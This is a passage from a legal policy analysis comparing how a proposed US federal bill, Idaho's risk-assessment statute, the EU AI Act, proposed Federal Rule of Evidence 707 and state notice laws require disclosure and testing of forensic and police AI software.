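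Clause (b) would abolish the trade-secret privilege for relevant evidence in criminal proceedings "in the United States courts". It would leave other federal rules unchanged, so a judge could still issue a protective order. By itself the clause would change little, because federal prosecutors have to hand over only what the government possesses or controls, and the vendor usually has the code.

Clause (f) would go much further. The defendant would receive the results of any analysis by forensic software, along with the source code and an executable for the version used in the case, earlier versions, instructions, and relevant files and data. The executable would have to be suitable for testing, unlike the material the experts received in *Ellis*. The defendant would also receive a report that names the developer, the laboratory and the version, and lists recent changes, including any bugs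 and what the developer did about them. The defendant would not have to show a particularized need. The clause is not limited to results that prosecutors plan to use at trial, so it would apparently cover a face search like the one in *Miles*.

Clauses (a), (d) and (e) deal with testing. NIST, which already tests face recognition, would have a year to set up a programme to write standards on error rates, reproducibility and differences between demographic groups. NIST would test each tool on realistic samples, including incomplete and contaminated ones, and look for the point at which the tool stops being reliable. It would publish the results and test again after any update that may affect the tool's performance or output. Developers would have to publish how they built and tested their tools and describe the data they used.

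Under clause (c), federal law enforcement agencies and the laboratories that serve them could use only software that NIST had tested, and would have to publish their own validation studies. Under clause (g), results would be inadmissible in "any criminal case" unless the developer had submitted the software for testing and had made no material change since the last test. The developer and the users would also have to give up any legal claims against the defence for analysing or testing the software.

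### Problems with the bill's wording

The penalty does not match the duty to disclose. A vendor that submitted its program to NIST and signed the waiver would satisfy clause (g) even if it refused to give the defendant the code. Clause (f) does not specify who has to provide the code, so prosecutors could reply, as they did in the Cybercheck cases, that they do not have it. The judge would then have to rely on the ordinary penalties. A better clause would make the results inadmissible if the defence did not receive a working copy of the program and its code by a set date.

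Clause (g) also sets no pass mark, which makes the exclusion weaker than it first appears. Software would remain admissible as long as NIST had tested it, even if it did badly. This may be sensible, since a DNA program that fails on four-person mixtures may be sound on two-person ones, and a judge would at least have published figures for each.

The clause is too strict in another respect. STRmix's developers corrected the Queensland fault within two weeks, but the bill would have required courts to exclude results from the corrected version until NIST had tested it. This would give developers a reason to delay fixing faults they discovered. The bill could have avoided this by letting laboratories use an urgent correction for a few months while NIST tested it.

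The drafters also did not give the exclusion a later starting date, so, taken literally, it would have applied before NIST had written any standards or tested anything. It would have bound the defence too. A defendant who hoped to clear himself with TrueAllele could not have used the result unless Cybergenetics had submitted the program.

It is unclear whether the bill would apply in state courts, where most American prosecutions take place. Clause (b) refers to "the United States courts", which most naturally means federal courts, but clause (g) refers to "any criminal case", which could include state trials. The sponsors' own summary describes the testing requirements as duties of federal law enforcement. Congress has some power over evidence in state courts. In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the US Supreme Court upheld a federal law that kept certain road safety records out of evidence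 in both state and federal proceedings. But that case involved civil claims and records tied to a federal programme. The Supreme Court also expects Congress to use plain words before it displaces a traditional state function such as running criminal trials, and the difference between clauses (b) and (g) makes this bill less plain.

If the bill applied only in federal courts, it would miss nearly all the disputes that prompted it. Of the 24 contests over TrueAllele's code that Cen and colleagues counted, only one was in a federal court, and that judge ordered disclosure without the bill. The bill would have helped the defendant in *Anderson*, who failed to get the code from a federal appeals court in 2026, but not Chubbs, Pickett, Wakefield or Rankin.

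The bill fits DNA software better than trained models. It names source code but not model weights. An executable that runs on the expert's computer would normally contain the weights, so a defendant in a face recognition case would still get a working copy. He would probably not get the training data, because clause (f) covers files and data used for the analysis in his case. He would have only the public description. If NIST demanded figures, that description would contain more than NEC gave the court in *Bridges*.

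The bill would be harder to apply to products that depend on another company's model. It defines forensic software as any software that uses an automated or partly automated process to "process, analyze, or interpret evidence". That could include Draft One, Axon's report-writing program, and perhaps even a spreadsheet. Draft One uses OpenAI's model. Axon cannot supply an executable of that model, and OpenAI may update it more often than NIST could test it.

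### Idaho opens the records

Idaho's law is much narrower and covers pretrial risk assessment tools. These tools score facts about an arrested person, such as earlier convictions, to estimate whether that person will miss a court date or commit a crime if released. A judge may use the score when setting bail. MuckRock's *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools* quotes Greg Chaney, the Republican who sponsored the law, as saying it was "quite frightening" for a secret model to influence bail or a sentence because of something a person had not yet done.

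The statute, reproduced in FindLaw's *Idaho Statutes Title 19. Criminal Procedure § 19-1910. Pretrial risk assessment tools*, has three main provisions:

- Everything the builder used to build or validate the tool must be open to public inspection, auditing and testing, along with continuing records of how officials use and validate it.
- If a court has considered a score, or an expert witness has relied on one, a party to the criminal case may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's own score.
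- No builder or user may rely on trade secrets or other intellectual property to block discovery of the public records described in the first provision, in a criminal or a civil case.

The Idaho statute is broader than the federal bill in one way, because it gives the public the training data as well as a description of them. It has no privacy exception for the people in the data, although other Idaho laws may protect some of those records. It also sets no penalty, so if a builder refused to comply, a judge would have to use the court's general powers.

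According to EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre Trial Risk Assessments* (2019), the Idaho law is the first of its kind in any state and took effect on 1 July 2019. The law does not apply to sentencing, so it would not have helped someone in Eric Loomis's position, and it does not cover DNA software or face recognition.

The original bill, the Idaho Legislature's *Idaho 2019 H0118 Introduced* (2019), would have required public bodies to formally validate that a tool was free of bias before using it, and to post the report online. Opponents worried that this would obstruct the use of risk tools to release people who could not afford bail. Legislators dropped the validation requirement but kept the transparency provisions, which Chaney hoped would let watchdogs expose any bias. The final version also barred trade-secret claims in civil cases, which the original had not.

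There is little evidence of the law's effects. In November 2024, the Idaho Supreme Court ordered that from January 2025 Idaho judges could consider only tools it had approved (*In Re*, 2024). It approved two, the Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment and the Public Safety Assessment, and required local validation every five years. Both are simple points systems with public scoring rules, so a defendant can check a score by hand. Chaney wanted this result, but the court did not mention his statute in the order and said it chose the tools because they were nationally validated. Bannock County, which adopted the Public Safety Assessment in 2023, chose it as nationally validated and the fairest, most effective and safest option, and did not list openness as a reason.

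The law therefore shows at most that a state can ban secret bail tools and still have others to use. It is weak evidence about vendors of DNA or face recognition software, because their products would be much harder to replace with a published list of points.

### The EU gives access to regulators

The EU's AI Act of 2024 takes almost the opposite approach to Idaho's. Vendors must disclose a great deal, but mainly to regulators, who must keep it confidential. These duties apply to uses the Act lists as high-risk, which for police include identifying people from their faces at a distance, assessing the reliability of evidence, and predicting whether a particular person will offend. Gunshot detectors and software that predicts which streets will have burglaries do not clearly fit any of these descriptions.

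In the EU, a vendor of a high-risk system has to prepare technical documentation before selling the system. This covers the system's design, the main choices and assumptions behind it, the origin and characteristics of the training data, how people labelled the data, and the test results. The vendor must also give police instructions that state the system's accuracy and the conditions that may reduce it. An EU police force should therefore get with the product at least some of the information about bias that a British force had to find out for itself after *Bridges*.

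Article 74 of the EU AI Act lets a regulator, which for police systems will usually be a data protection authority, inspect the documentation and the full training, validation and testing datasets. The regulator can demand source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system complies with the Act and has exhausted other methods of testing and auditing or found them insufficient.

This order makes sense for trained models and for faults like the one in EuroForMix, which testing exposed. It would work less well for a fault like the Alcotest's, which nobody suspected before the review of Draeger's code. A regulator could argue that testing is generally not enough to find rare faults, but the vendor would probably ask for a specific reason.

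Article 78 requires regulators to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. If a police force built the system itself, the documentation stays on the force's premises, where only regulatory staff with the right security clearance may see it. Regulators must also consult before sharing confidential information about police systems with one another if sharing it could endanger public or national security.

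The public will learn very little about police AI from the EU's AI Act. The Act creates a database of high-risk systems, and anyone will be able to search most of it. But Article 49 puts police systems in a secure section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can open. A resident could look up a program that sorts job applications, but not one that the local police use to search for faces, even if the vendor advertises it by name.

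Defendants get somewhat more, because Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles a person to a clear explanation of the part a high-risk system played in a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. That might cover an arrest based on a face match, but EU or national law can restrict the right. The right does not extend to the system's code or a working copy, and whether a defendant can get those depends on each country's criminal procedure. A regulator that finds a serious fault can order a correction or take the system off the market, but the Act does not require it to tell people who were convicted with the system's help. A vendor that breaks its main duties faces fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

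None of these duties yet applies to the listed uses. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in July 2026. The Act as first passed also gave systems that public authorities were already using until August 2030, so the duties may apply to some police tools later than to others.

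### Proposed Rule 707

A court can also pressure vendors by refusing evidence that nobody has shown to be reliable. Federal judges already do this with expert witnesses under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which contains the *Daubert* standard. The rule does not clearly apply when no expert testifies. In a forthcoming article described in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), law professor Bellin gives the example of a police officer who tells the jury that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit, which no rule of evidence squarely forbids.

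Rule 707 would close that gap. Federal rule-makers published the first version for comment in August 2025. It would have applied the Rule 702 tests to "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) describes the response as mixed. Most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad. Some saw no problem yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already hearing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases.

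Judge Furman, who chairs the committee, reports that it rewrote the rule in May 2026 to cover only artificial intelligence. Anyone offering AI output as evidence would have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system had produced it reliably. In exceptional cases, other proof, such as convincing validation tests, could be enough.

The rule itself would not order anyone to disclose anything. Its effect on secrecy would come from the explanatory note, which lists what a judge should usually consider:

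- whether the training data represent the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances;
- what records the system keeps, and whether someone can reproduce the output;
- whether independent evaluators and the opposing side have access to the system, for example through research licences;
- whether the opposing side has learned enough about how and why the system works.

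A vendor that refused all access would make its customers' evidence harder to admit. If the rule applied, the ban on testing STRmix with samples from outside the case would count against the software under the fourth item.

But Rule 707 would seldom apply to the disputes over secrecy that courts have had. An expert normally presents a DNA program's results, so Rule 702 already governs them. Mosher himself testified for Cybercheck. Rule 707 also could not apply to a search that prosecutors keep out of the trial, as in *Miles*. It would matter most for a face match presented by an officer who, in Furman's words, "merely 'pressed the button'". It would bind only federal courts, although many states model their rules on the federal ones.

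The rule is also a long way from taking effect. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee above Furman's agreed in June 2026 to take no action for now. A revised version would need another round of public comment, then Supreme Court approval and time for Congress to object. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee then scheduled a symposium for October to ask experts whether the rule was needed, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee on Evidence*.

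The committee kept a redraft of the proposal for further study, so Bellin's statement that the proposal did not survive public comment is true only of the 2025 wording. The redraft still looks unlikely to be adopted. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

### Laws that reveal only that police used AI

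Legislators have found it easier to require notice. California's Senate Bill 524, passed in 2025, applies when police use AI to write all or part of an official report. The report must state prominently that AI was used and name each program, and the officer must sign to confirm that the facts are correct. The police must keep the program's first draft for as long as they keep the report, and record who used the program and which video or audio it drew on. A Utah law passed the same year also requires a notice on such reports.

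Keeping the draft may help defendants more than the notice does. EFF reported in 2025 that Axon had designed Draft One not to save its drafts. If an officer's report contains a false statement, a defence lawyer with the draft and the recording can find out whether it came from the program or the officer. Without the draft, the officer could blame the program and the vendor could blame the officer. The statute does not entitle a defendant to the draft, but it ensures that the draft exists if the defendant requests it.

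Maryland's 2024 law on face recognition requires a little more detail about the case. Prosecutors must tell defendants that police used the technology, name the system, describe the databases searched, and hand over the results that led police to investigate them further. Officers there can no longer conceal a search with a phrase like "investigative means". These disclosures resemble part of what New Jersey's justices gave Miles, but Maryland defendants get them without asking a judge.

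Notice laws like these are easy for police to follow and avoid most of the argument about trade secrets, but only because they do not cover the vendor's unpublished error rates, training data or code. Maryland's list also omits results that did not lead police to the defendant, so a second search like the one that ranked Miles eighth might never become known.
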